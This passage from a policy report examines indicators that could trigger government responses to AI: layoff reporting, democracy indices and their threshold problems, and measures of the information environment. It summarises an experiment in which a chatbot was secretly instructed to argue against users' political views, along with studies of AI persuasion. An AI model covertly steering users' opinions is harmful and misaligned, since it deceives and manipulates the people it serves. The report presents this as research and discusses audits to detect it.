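Layoff notices also miss reduced hiring, which seems to be the main way AI affects young workers. According to Dunn, a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor, New York requires a notice when a layoff affects a third of an employer's workforce or at least 250 people at one site. An insurer that laid off 200 of its 1,000 clerks would not meet either condition, and one that stopped replacing clerks who left would have no layoff to report.

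Lawmakers elsewhere are nevertheless adopting similar rules, which Giella describes.

| Measure | What employers must report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Whether job cuts covered by layoff notices are connected to AI or other new technology | In effect since October 2026 |
| California's SB 951 | Whether AI is responsible for mass layoffs, relocations or terminations | Takes effect in July 2027 |
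| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs, reported to the US Department of Labor | Before Congress |

California's law also requires the state to publish a summary of technological displacement every quarter and to study AI's effect on hiring. The study may be more useful than the notices because it could cover jobs that employers never advertised. Representative Sara Jacobs, who supports the federal bill, expects it to produce data on changes in hiring too. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, which reviews the federal bill and five others, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

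Tying a trigger to these reports would make them less reliable. If a high count of layoffs attributed to AI led to limits on AI, employers that depend on it would have a reason not to cite it. If laid-off workers received extra benefits when their employer cited AI, sympathetic employers might cite it too often. The reports could still help researchers decide which companies to study, especially if officials checked a sample against payroll and software records.

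### The precedent of trade assistance

The United States has already tried basing aid to workers on why they lost their jobs. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to compensate people harmed by freer trade. Workers had to show that foreign trade had contributed to their job loss, for instance because competing imports had increased or their employer had moved production abroad. Those who qualified could receive extended unemployment benefits, training, help with moving and a tax credit for health insurance.

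Dunn reports that critics considered the program too narrow and its benefits inadequate. It also helped people only after they had lost their jobs. Congress let it expire in June 2022, and since then only workers with previously approved petitions have received benefits.

Proving that AI caused a job loss would be harder than proving that imports did. Imports pass through customs, so officials can check whether more foreign shirts arrived in the year a shirt factory closed, but no agency records how much work an insurer has given to an AI system. A young person the insurer never hired would also have no lost job to base a claim on.

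Dunn suggests enrolling workers in similar benefits automatically whenever they receive a mass layoff notice, whatever the reason. Workers would get help sooner, nobody would lose benefits for lack of evidence, and the government would save the cost of investigating claims. But the benefits themselves would cost more. If AI were responsible for 21 percent of job cuts, as the Challenger count implies, covering everyone would mean helping almost five times as many people. People who never got a first job would still need separate help, such as subsidized training.

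### Acting with or without attribution

A government that waits to act until researchers can attribute job losses to AI will act late. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the decline among young workers in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. A year later, with much more data, they still did not claim that AI had caused it. The Danish study established more about AI's causal effect, but its results came out 15 months after the period they describe.

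The alternative is to respond to the harm without establishing whether AI caused it, as Extended Benefits already does. That suits income support, which helps people whatever the cause.

Slowing AI deployment without first determining whether AI caused the harm to jobs would be much riskier. The outlook for jobs exposed to AI began to worsen in early 2022, so a rule that attributed any such decline to AI could have been triggered before ChatGPT existed.

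A government could adopt a weaker test and act only if employment falls further in exposed jobs than in others. This would screen out a slump that affected all occupations equally, but not declines like those of 2001 and 2008, when young people in exposed jobs also fared worse. Officials would therefore still have to consider other causes before restricting AI.

The law would also have to specify who bears the burden of proof. If the government had to show that AI had reduced employment, the Budget Lab comparison would not justify any limit. If AI companies had to show that employers had not turned all the time saved into job losses, they could not do so with the same data.

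## Democracy indices as indicators

Nobody can count how democratic a country is the way a statistical office counts unemployed people, so researchers have to decide what democracy consists of, ask people to judge each part and combine the judgments into a number. Several organizations do this every year for nearly every country, so a government worried about AI's effect on democracy could choose among their published scores.

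### How V-Dem makes its scores

The most detailed scores come from Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its roughly 4,200 experts, most of them academics, answer narrow questions about countries they know well, such as how far the government censors the media. Typically, five or more experts answer each question for each country. Most questions have a scale from 0 to 4, with a written definition for each step.

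Some experts are stricter than others. Suppose media freedom in a country has a true level of 0.6 on a hidden scale. A lenient expert gives a 3 to anything above 0.5, while a strict one gives a 3 only above 0.7. They agree about the country, but the first answers 3 and the second answers 2. V-Dem's statistical model estimates each expert's cutoffs by comparing experts with one another, then finds the level that best explains all their answers. It gives less weight to experts whose answers often move in the opposite direction from everyone else's.

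V-Dem then combines the answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, describe the Electoral Democracy Index, which has five parts: the right to vote, whether officials are elected, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. With equal weights, which simplifies the real formula slightly, the index is

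½ × (average of the five parts) + ½ × (product of the five parts)

Multiplying the scores makes one serious failure count heavily. If a country scores 0.9 on four parts and 0.3 on freedom of expression, the average is 0.78 but the product is 0.20, and the index is halfway between them, at 0.49. The Liberal Democracy Index combines this index with a measure of courts, legislatures and individual rights.

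V-Dem also publishes an uncertainty interval for each score, and the interval is wider when experts disagree. The US score on the liberal index for 2025 is 0.57, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.62. This is a 68 percent interval, so it is about half as wide as the 95 percent interval that economists would usually report.

V-Dem's scores describe each country on December 31 and come out the following March. V-Dem recalculates the whole dataset every year with more experts and better data, so old scores can change. A law that used the index would have to specify which edition counts.

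### Two other ways to measure democracy

Analysts at Freedom House, a pro-democracy organization in Washington, meet to agree on scores for 25 indicators instead of using a statistical model. The scores add up to a maximum of 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. Knutsen and colleagues repeat an older criticism that Freedom House has no clearly specified concept of democracy, measures some things more than once and doesn't justify how it adds up the points. Freedom House also publishes no uncertainty interval, so a reader can't tell whether a one-point change reflects a real change in the country.

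In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng tried to build an index that relies as little as possible on expert judgment. It averages 12 facts about each country, including whether the ruling party lost the last election, how large the winner's share of the vote was, whether several parties could compete and whether the constitution limits a leader's time in office. Two people with the same records should reach nearly the same score. But Little and Meng warn that the index is only meant to summarize worldwide trends. A single election result can move one country's score sharply, so the index would make a poor trigger for a national government.

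### The 2026 editions

V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), published on March 17, counts 44 countries that were becoming less democratic at the end of 2025 and 18 that were becoming more democratic. Liberal democracy had fallen back to its 1978 level for the average person in the world and to its 1995 level for the average country. The figure for the average person is worse because it gives more weight to populous countries, such as India and the United States.

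Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators thought some of these conclusions were overstated. In a commentary in the same report, they point out that the average country's score on the liberal index fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025, and that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change. They agree that the most notable change was in the United States.

Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline* (2026) found that global freedom declined for the 20th consecutive year, with conditions worsening in 54 countries and improving in 35. The US score was the lowest since the 100-point scale began in 2002, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026).

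| US score | 2024 | 2025 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, liberal democracy | 0.75 | 0.57 | −24% |
| V-Dem, electoral democracy | 0.84 | 0.74 | −12% |
| Freedom House | 84 | 81 | −4% |

V-Dem and Freedom House both scored the United States lower, but they disagree on how much it declined. A trigger set to fire when a country's score fell by a tenth in one year would have fired on either V-Dem index but not on Freedom House's. V-Dem also no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy, while Freedom House still rates it "Free".

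Nord and colleagues attribute most of the American decline to a president who concentrated power and a Congress that let it happen. Their score for oversight of the executive fell from 3.2 out of 4 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025. They also cite pressure on the media, universities and courts. Election scores hardly moved, partly because V-Dem updates them only in years when a country holds elections. Any change in how the United States ran its November 2026 midterms will therefore first appear in the next edition.

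### The dispute over expert judgment

Little and Meng doubt that the world as a whole has become much less democratic. In their data, ruling parties kept losing elections at about the same rate as in the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, 234 leaders reached their term limits. Sixty tried to stay on and 34 succeeded, with no clear trend. The evidence on the press was mixed, since governments jailed more journalists but fewer were murdered. Overall, their index was almost as high in 2020 as it had ever been.

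One possible explanation is that experts became more pessimistic. If news about threats to democracy affects all of them at once, then

change in measured democracy = real change + change in shared bias

V-Dem's model accounts for some experts being stricter than others, but it assumes that each expert's strictness stays constant over time. If experts have become stricter, their ratings could show a decline in democracy that did not happen. Leaders may also have turned to subtler methods of undermining democracy that simple counts miss. Little and Meng accept that both could be true, but argue that people who claim a major global decline should have to provide stronger evidence.

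Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, reply that Little and Meng counted the wrong things. In recent decades, elected leaders have usually weakened democracy by putting pressure on courts, journalists and civil society, not by stuffing ballot boxes. Among more democratic countries, the correlation between Little and Meng's index and V-Dem's electoral index is only 0.16. Knutsen and colleagues also argue that pessimism would have to affect most experts on many questions before it changed the index much. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts to rate selected earlier years as well, so that they judge the present against a longer history. But Knutsen and colleagues concede that V-Dem's model probably could not correct the scores if all of a country's experts became stricter at the same time.

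In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025), V-Dem researchers Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues later tested directly whether pessimism about global democracy affects how experts judge their own countries. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88 percent of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide. A randomly chosen half answered a question about global democracy before rating the trend in their own country. If pessimism had an effect, this group should have given lower ratings. Its average was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 in the other group, a difference small enough to be chance.

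The experts also rated the trend in their country's restaurants. Those who had first thought about global democracy rated it 0.08 lower, a statistically significant difference. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep global trends out of their judgments on the subject they know best. That is plausible, but the margin of error for the democracy question ranges from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, which includes an effect as large as the one on restaurants. One survey question is also a much weaker influence than years of worrying news.

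Other work falls between the two positions. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* used observable facts to predict democracy scores and found no change or at most a modest decline in the world average. In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Gorokhovskaia (2024) defends Freedom House against the suggestion that American media influence its analysts, noting that most of them live outside the United States.

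The dispute is mainly about small changes in a world average. Little and Meng note in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that both sides agree democracy is declining in at least some countries. A trigger that responded only to large national declines would therefore be easier to defend. Shared bias among experts could still affect a trigger designed for AI. If experts read every week that AI was undermining democracy, they might all rate countries more strictly, and scores would fall even where nothing had changed.

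### Choosing a threshold

A trigger should ignore changes that are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. For established democracies such as France and Germany, V-Dem's liberal index has a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the errors in two successive years were independent, the standard deviation of the change between them would be

√(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07

A fall would then have to be about twice that, or 0.14, to be clearly more than noise. The real threshold is probably lower, because many of the same experts rate both years and tend to repeat their errors.

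The US fall of 0.18 passes this test easily. The next-largest fall in 2025 was only about a third as big, so only the US would have crossed a threshold of 0.14. V-Dem counts only 36 larger one-year falls among 25,464 annual scores since 1789. Six of those have occurred since the start of 2000, and Nord and colleagues classify five as military coups and one, in Tunisia, as a president's seizure of power. All six happened before the release of ChatGPT. Large, sudden falls therefore reliably show that something has gone wrong, but they are poor evidence that AI is responsible.

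A lower threshold would be crossed more often. About 0.64 percent of V-Dem's annual scores on the electoral index show a fall larger than the 0.10 drop in the United States, which is about one a year across 179 countries.

Most democratic decline is gradual, however, so a rule based on one year would miss it. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary took more than four years to cause a decline as large as the recent American one, and Narendra Modi's in India took about a decade. Nord and colleagues therefore add up yearly falls of more than 0.01 on the electoral index and record an episode of decline when the total reaches 0.1. They treat totals below 0.05 as noise and put countries that have reached 0.075 on a watch list.

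This rule catches slow declines, but it would be a very noisy trigger for AI policy. It identified 50 countries in decline in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, and 44 in 2025, so the trigger would have fired most often before generative AI was widely available. The list also changes quickly. South Korea was on it one year and close to qualifying as a country in recovery the next.

### Evidence that AI weakens democracy

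AI could plausibly harm democracy in several ways, but there is much less evidence of how much harm it has done. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield et al., 2024) sorts the possible effects into three groups. AI could change what citizens know when they make political choices, disrupt or support procedures such as elections, and strengthen or weaken the principles on which democracy rests. Some of these effects are good, such as helping people with opposing views find common ground. The paper does not estimate how much AI has changed any country's score on a democracy index.

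Persuasion and fake election content get the most public attention, and indicators of the information environment should detect them sooner than an annual democracy score. Surveillance more directly affects the institutions that V-Dem measures. Facial recognition, for example, lets a small police force identify people in a crowd, so a ruler depends less on officers who might refuse orders.

Some of the best evidence that AI affects political control comes from China. *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 study by Martin Beraja and colleagues, compared local governments' purchases of facial recognition with records of unrest. Governments bought more of it after protests, and the purchases reduced later unrest. This shows that AI can help an authoritarian government stay in control, but not that it can turn a democracy into an autocracy. V-Dem's index would hardly register the effect, because China is already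 in the bottom tenth of countries and its score has little room to fall.

Showing that AI had lowered a democracy's score would be harder than showing that it had reduced employment. Economists can compare hundreds of occupations with different exposure to AI, but political scientists have fewer than 200 countries to compare, most of which gained access to chatbots at about the same time. Countries whose governments buy a lot of surveillance technology also differ in other ways, and a government that is already suppressing dissent has more reason to buy it. Coups, economic crises and leaders who want more power lowered democracy scores long before modern AI and still do.

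### When the government is the one being scored

Most governments dislike high unemployment, so they have some reason to respond when it rises. But a democracy score may fall because of something the government wants to do. Suppose a president has weakened the courts and uses AI to track protesters. A trigger that required the president's interior ministry to restrict surveillance would depend on the people least willing to comply. They could dispute the score, delay the restriction or ask a friendly legislature to repeal the rule.

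Congress's ability to constrain the president fell more in 2025 than any other part of the US liberal index, from 0.86 to 0.61. A law that relied on Congress to act when the index fell would have depended on the institution whose weakness caused much of the fall.

Governments can also put pressure on the people who produce the scores. Freedom House takes no government money for its annual index, but HeraldNet's *It’s a free country — for 21 percent of the world* notes that cuts in US funding affected the organization. About 61 percent of V-Dem's experts were born or live in the main country they rate. That helps them judge it well, but it could expose some of them or their families to retaliation if a low score had legal consequences.

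A trigger is more likely to work if someone outside the government being scored decides how to respond. For example, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US agency that gives grants to poorer countries, has long used Freedom House scores to help decide which countries qualify. A government with a low score can complain, but it doesn't control the grant. Democracies could similarly agree to stop exporting AI surveillance systems to any country whose score had fallen by a set amount, and developers could write the same condition into their contracts. The country might still buy from another supplier or build its own system.

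A rule triggered by a falling democracy score would be safer if it restricted only the state's own use of AI, for example by requiring a judge's approval for each facial recognition search. If the rule instead gave ministers broad powers to restrict AI, a government that was already silencing critics could use those powers against a chatbot that criticized it or a newspaper that used AI to search leaked documents. Courts or regional governments could enforce the narrower rule if they were still independent, which is a reason to adopt it before the score falls.

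### Narrower measures

A government could avoid some of these problems by measuring how public bodies use AI. Suppose a benefits agency lets an AI system decide some claims while staff decide the rest. In one month, applicants appeal 200 of the system's refusals and win 60 (30 percent). They appeal 300 of the staff's refusals and win 45 (15 percent). The agency knows who or what made each decision, so it doesn't have to separate AI's effect from the effects of a coup or an economic crisis. The system may have received harder claims, but the agency could check by randomly assigning a sample of claims to the system or to staff. If the difference remained, the trigger could return all claims to staff until the developer had fixed the problem.

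A national democracy score could easily miss harm from a government's use of algorithms. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to help choose which parents to investigate for childcare benefit fraud, and the authority wrongly ordered thousands of families to repay large sums. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021, yet the Netherlands still ranks in the top tenth of countries on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index.

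Surveillance is harder to measure well. In 2019, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries, including about half of the advanced democracies. Some police forces use facial recognition under strict rules, so the number that have it would be a poor indicator of repression. The number of searches without a judge's approval and the number of people identified at lawful protests would measure the harm more directly. But police would have to report these figures themselves, and intelligence agencies would probably refuse.

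*A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Democratic Erosion Consortium, 2025) recommends tracking specific events in each country, such as a leader's attacks on democratic rules or protests in defense of them. Outside researchers could keep a similar list for AI, adding an entry whenever police used AI to scan a protest or a court found an automated decision unlawful. They could update it every week rather than waiting for the next annual score. But the list would depend on journalists and courts to reveal such cases, so a drop in new entries would be reassuring only if both were still free to do so.

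## Measuring the health of the information environment

Voters can respond to police scanning a protest, or to a court striking down an automated decision, only if they hear about it, which depends on the information environment. AI could damage that environment by filling it with false or worthless material. Whoever controls a popular chatbot could also use it to nudge millions of people toward one opinion. A government that wanted such damage to trigger a policy response would first have to define a healthy information environment.

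### What "health" could mean

A healthy information environment can mean an accurate one, where most of what people read and believe is true. It can also mean one where people trust the sources that deserve it. Health could also mean diversity, so that people can compare many independent sources, or resistance to manipulation, so that nobody can secretly shift public opinion.

These goals can conflict. A government that closes every critical newspaper reduces diversity, but surveys might then show more trust in the news. Teaching people to doubt what they see online makes them harder to fool but may also make them doubt accurate reporting.

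A single index would have to weigh one goal against another. For example, country A might score 80 for accuracy and 40 for diversity, while country B scores 50 and 80. B scores higher overall if the two goals have equal weight (65 to 60), but A scores higher if accuracy counts for 70 percent (68 to 59). Researchers who build democracy indices face the same problem, but they broadly agree that fair elections and free speech belong in the index. There is no similar agreement about what belongs in an information index, and platforms and AI companies hold much of the data it would need. A government therefore has to choose among partial measures.

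### Trust in news

The best-known survey is the annual Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. The institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that news audiences are increasingly uneasy about political, economic and technological turbulence. According to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*, 37 percent of people trust the news, the lowest figure since the Reuters Institute began measuring it. Trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets surveyed.

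The institute surveyed nearly 100,000 people online in January and February, with quotas for age and gender, according to the trade publication Press Gazette (Tobitt, 2026). The share using AI chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent worldwide but did not change in the United Kingdom or the United States.

The sample averages about 2,000 people per market. Even if it were perfectly random, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points for a trust level of 37 percent, and about 3 points for a change between two years. A national trigger set at a 2-point fall in trust would therefore often fire by chance. The survey is also annual, so a fall in trust that began in March would first show up 15 months later.

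A fall in trust is also hard to interpret. The percentage of people who express trust drops whether they stop believing an unreliable website, which leaves them better off, or a careful newspaper, which leaves them worse off. Chatbot use is ambiguous too, because someone who asks a chatbot to explain the national budget may end up better informed.

### AI-written text

To estimate how much online text AI writes, researchers sample web pages and run a detector, a program that judges from patterns in the wording whether a model wrote a passage. The estimates depend heavily on what researchers count. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite estimated that AI wrote about half of new English-language articles. The same year, the search-analysis company Ahrefs found some AI-written text on about three-quarters of new web pages, but only 2.5 percent were entirely AI-written.

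Graphite also found that people had written 86 percent of the articles in Google's search results and AI only 14 percent, although AI produced about half of the articles published.

Detectors make mistakes, and their accuracy changes as models improve. If p is the true share of AI-written pages, s the share of those pages that the detector catches and f the share of human-written pages that it wrongly flags, then

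measured share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose 20 percent of texts are AI-written, and a detector flags 90 percent of them along with 5 percent of human-written texts. The measured share of AI-written text is then 22 percent. A year later, the true share might have risen to 26 percent, while newer models had made AI-written text harder to detect, so that the detector caught only 65 percent of it. With the same false positive rate, the measured share would fall to 20.6 percent even though the true share had risen.

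The share also doesn't measure quality or influence. An AI-written page of car-repair tips that nobody reads counts as much as a false story on a local news site. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, November 2026) also points to an investigation by the Philadelphia news site Billy Penn, which found that the author pages of at least three journalists on centraljersey.com included stories they had not written. A few cases like this could matter more to a town than thousands of worthless pages, because residents may have no other source of local news.

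### Deepfakes and false beliefs

A deepfake is a realistic video, image or recording of someone doing or saying something that never happened. In early 2025, the British government published a widely repeated projection that 8 million deepfakes would be shared that year, up from 500,000 in 2023. Nobody can count the deepfakes shared in private messages. Lists of reported cases are more reliable, but they also grow when journalists look harder. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) develops a way to estimate how much AI-made content candidates post across platforms, including unpaid posts. The method covers only content that a detector can recognize, so it is most likely to miss the best fakes.

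Another approach is to ask people whether they believe specific false claims. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, started a monthly index with the pollster YouGov. The index measures the share of Americans who believe at least one of three false claims then in circulation. The first reading was about half.

The share of people who believe at least one false claim depends on how many claims are tested. If 20 percent of people believe each claim, and believing one makes a person no more likely to believe another, the share is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, with three claims and 67 percent with five. The claims also have to change as old ones fade, so a rise may mean only that this month's false claims were more plausible.

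A better test would mix true and false claims and measure the gap between belief in each. If 60 percent of people believe the true claims and 30 percent believe the false ones, the gap is 30 points. After a campaign urging people to be skeptical, the figures might be 45 and 15 percent. Belief in falsehoods has halved, but the gap is still 30 points, so people have become more doubtful without getting better at telling true from false.

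### How far AI can move opinion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a company could influence users by secretly instructing its chatbot to do so. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

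For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without those instructions, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| Movement toward the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
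|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points in a hypothetical vote on paying $1,500 a month | 1 | 21 |
| 95 percent confidence interval for the vote | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade covertly. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject. This happened even though Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the service partway through. The mentions were brief, and even among people who encountered the covert arguments, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

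Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company that made its chatbot argue harder would influence users more but would also be easier to catch.

The experiment doesn't set an upper limit on what a company could do. Its instructions were deliberately restrained, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive. But few people have firm views on the subject it used, and participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week. Covert persuasion on abortion or immigration would probably have achieved even less.

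*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders on British policy questions, using cash prizes to motivate the humans. AI moved opinion 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary people did, 4.6 points more than elite debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as canvassers did.

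AI's advantage over debaters seems to come from quantity. AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

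Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Why the experiments don't supply a threshold

Both experiments measure how far a conversation moves a person who has it. A population-level threshold also requires the number of people who have such conversations and how long the effect lasts. Roughly,

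change in public opinion = share of people reached × effect on each × share of the effect that remains

If a chatbot openly argues with 1 percent of voters and moves them by 21 points, average opinion across all voters shifts by 0.21 points. If only a seventh of that remains by election day, the shift is 0.03 points. But if the chatbot reaches 30 percent of voters the day before the vote, the shift is 6.3 points, enough to decide most close elections. Neither experiment shows which case is more realistic. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures that suggest a small reach for now. In late September 2026, about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

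The formula also assumes that everyone's opinion shifts in the same direction. In both the covert and the open conversations on basic income, the chatbot argued against whatever the participant already believed. If half of a country supports a policy, half opposes it, and 21 percent of each side switches, support is still 50 percent, and an ordinary opinion poll would show no change.

Even a one-sided shift of 1 point would be hard to detect. With two polls of 1,000 people each, the margin of error for a change is about 4.4 points. Reducing it to 1 point would require about 19,000 people per poll, and the result would still not show whether AI or something else had caused the shift.

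Checking the chatbots directly looks more promising. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly send a chatbot the same questions and look for new, more political answers. If a chatbot raised a subject in 3.4 percent of conversations, auditors would have about a 97 percent chance of seeing it at least once in 100 similar conversations (1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰). They would also need to know how often an unmodified chatbot raises the subject, and to avoid being recognized by the company.

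Such an audit would avoid much of the attribution problem, because it examines what the AI system does before anyone's opinion changes. It would not detect people using AI to write posts under false names, and a government could not use it to measure how much harm had occurred.

### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 are a useful case because campaigns used far more AI than before. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a count by the journalism institute Poynter, reported by Deck. The increase is so large mostly because they spent so little in 2024. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put all ad spending for the cycle at more than $7 billion by late October, so AI-generated ads accounted for less than 3 percent of the total.

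The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, kept its own count of AI ads. Its researchers searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, followed news reports and watched for AI-made images themselves (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). The May disclosure figure comes from the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and the October count comes from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

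| Count published | AI-made ads found | Spending | Share without a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 52% |
| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million | More than 70% |

The project calls its figures an undercount, since an ad without a disclaimer enters the list only if someone notices that it uses AI. The share without a disclaimer could therefore rise just because researchers get better at spotting such ads. The count also includes very different uses of AI, from a generated handshake in place of stock footage to the Texas ad in which Ken Paxton's Senate campaign showed a fake version of the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon.

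Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 88 percent of the spending in the October count, and their party then lost heavily. Talarico won even though he was among the candidates most often depicted in deepfakes. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the technology.

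A trigger based on spending or the number of ads would have fired well before the election, yet there is little sign that the ads changed who won. The ads may still have affected Talarico's margin, but nobody knows how large it would have been without them. To find out, researchers would have to show the ads to a randomly chosen group of voters and compare that group with one that had not seen them.

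The ads may also do harm that election results don't reveal. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to stop believing anything. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* similarly cites research indicating that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how voters see one candidate. Surveys of trust in elections would therefore be a better indicator of this harm than the number of ads, although trust also falls for many other reasons.

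### Canada's election panel

Canada has tried a form of guided discretion like that used in bank regulation, but without a published number to guide it. Under its *Critical Election Incident Public Protocol*, which first applied to the 2019 election, a panel of senior public servants jointly decided whether to tell the public about a threat to an election.

An announcement required one or more incidents that threatened Canada's ability to hold a free and fair election. The Government of Canada's *Key Considerations for Panel Decisions* lists what the panel weighs: how far the incident undermines a free and fair vote, whether it could damage the election's credibility, and how confident officials are in their information. The threshold is deliberately high because a warning could influence voters or give the people behind the incident the attention they wanted.

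The panel made no such announcement in the 2019, 2021 or 2025 elections. A public inquiry led by the judge Marie-Josée Hogue later examined the 2019 and 2021 elections. Hogue concluded that foreign interference had not changed which party won either election, but saw a reasonable possibility that false stories about a Conservative candidate had changed the result in one British Columbia district in 2021. The panel's decision not to make an announcement that year was therefore defensible for the country as a whole, but a warning may have been justified in that district. In her final report, published in January 2025, Hogue called the manipulation of information the biggest risk to Canadian democracy.

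The protocol was also limited to the official campaign, according to the Government of Canada's *Report on the assessment of the 2021 Critical Election Incident Public Protocol*, so it did not cover a false story that spread the month before.

In 2025 the panel put more effort into incidents below the threshold. Its members told a parliamentary committee that dealing with interference before it became critical was "an important change in focus" (openparliament.ca). During the campaign, for example, a government task force told the public about posts on the Chinese platform WeChat that targeted Mark Carney, the Liberal leader. The task force later described foreign interference in the election as "small scale" and often hard to attribute to a foreign actor (CJME radio).

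The government has since replaced the protocol with a directive that draws on the inquiry's recommendations. The Government of Canada's *Keeping Canada’s Election Free and Fair* explains that the panel now includes a member from outside government and must publish a report after every election. The panel may also recommend lesser steps, such as warning a candidate or contacting a social media company. These steps matter because a panel that can respond only with a very serious measure is likely to do nothing. The new directive still applies only while Parliament is dissolved for an election.

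### Article 36 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union's procedure can lead to orders as well as warnings. Article 36 of its Digital Services Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 36 DSA*, lets the European Commission act in a crisis if the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, recommends it. The Commission can require very large online platforms and search engines to assess whether their services contribute to a serious threat, and to take measures to prevent or limit any such contribution.

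The Digital Services Act (DSA) defines a crisis as extraordinary circumstances that lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. It sets no numerical threshold for "serious". DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s crisis approach* notes that lawmakers removed the Commission's power to declare a crisis alone, but argues that vague definitions still leave the Commission a great deal of power.

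The Commission does not appear to have used Article 36. In November 2025 it was still preparing a protocol with the board for responding to major incidents of information manipulation, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. Without a record of use, nobody knows how quickly the procedure would work or how often it would produce false alarms.

Article 36 is also an uncertain fit for AI. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it applies to a chatbot only if the Commission classifies the chatbot as one of these. An order can last three months and can be extended once, by up to three more. Such an order could suit a wave of deepfakes during a terrorist attack, but a ten-year decline in trust would hardly count as extraordinary circumstances, and a few months of emergency measures would be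 unlikely to reverse it.

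## The triggers proposed for AI so far

Most of the societal triggers that companies and politicians have proposed for AI deal with jobs, and nearly all of them date from 2026. GovAI reviewed six bills on AI and the workforce that members of Congress introduced in the year to mid-March 2026, and found they focused on collecting data and supporting training. It thought a fuller response would probably include labor policies that the government could scale up as AI's effects grew. Two AI companies and several politicians have now proposed roughly this kind of policy.

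### Anthropic's three tiers

The most detailed proposal is the economic policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. It proposes a different US government response for each of three levels of unemployment.

The lowest tier describes an economy with about 5 percent unemployment, where the overall rate looks normal but workers are losing and changing jobs quickly. Anthropic proposes giving every American a capital account, an investment fund that could include shares in AI companies. It also proposes wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job, and tax credits for companies that retrain and keep workers. Anthropic wants the accounts to start before any disruption is visible because they need years to grow, so the 5 percent figure describes ordinary times more than it sets a threshold.

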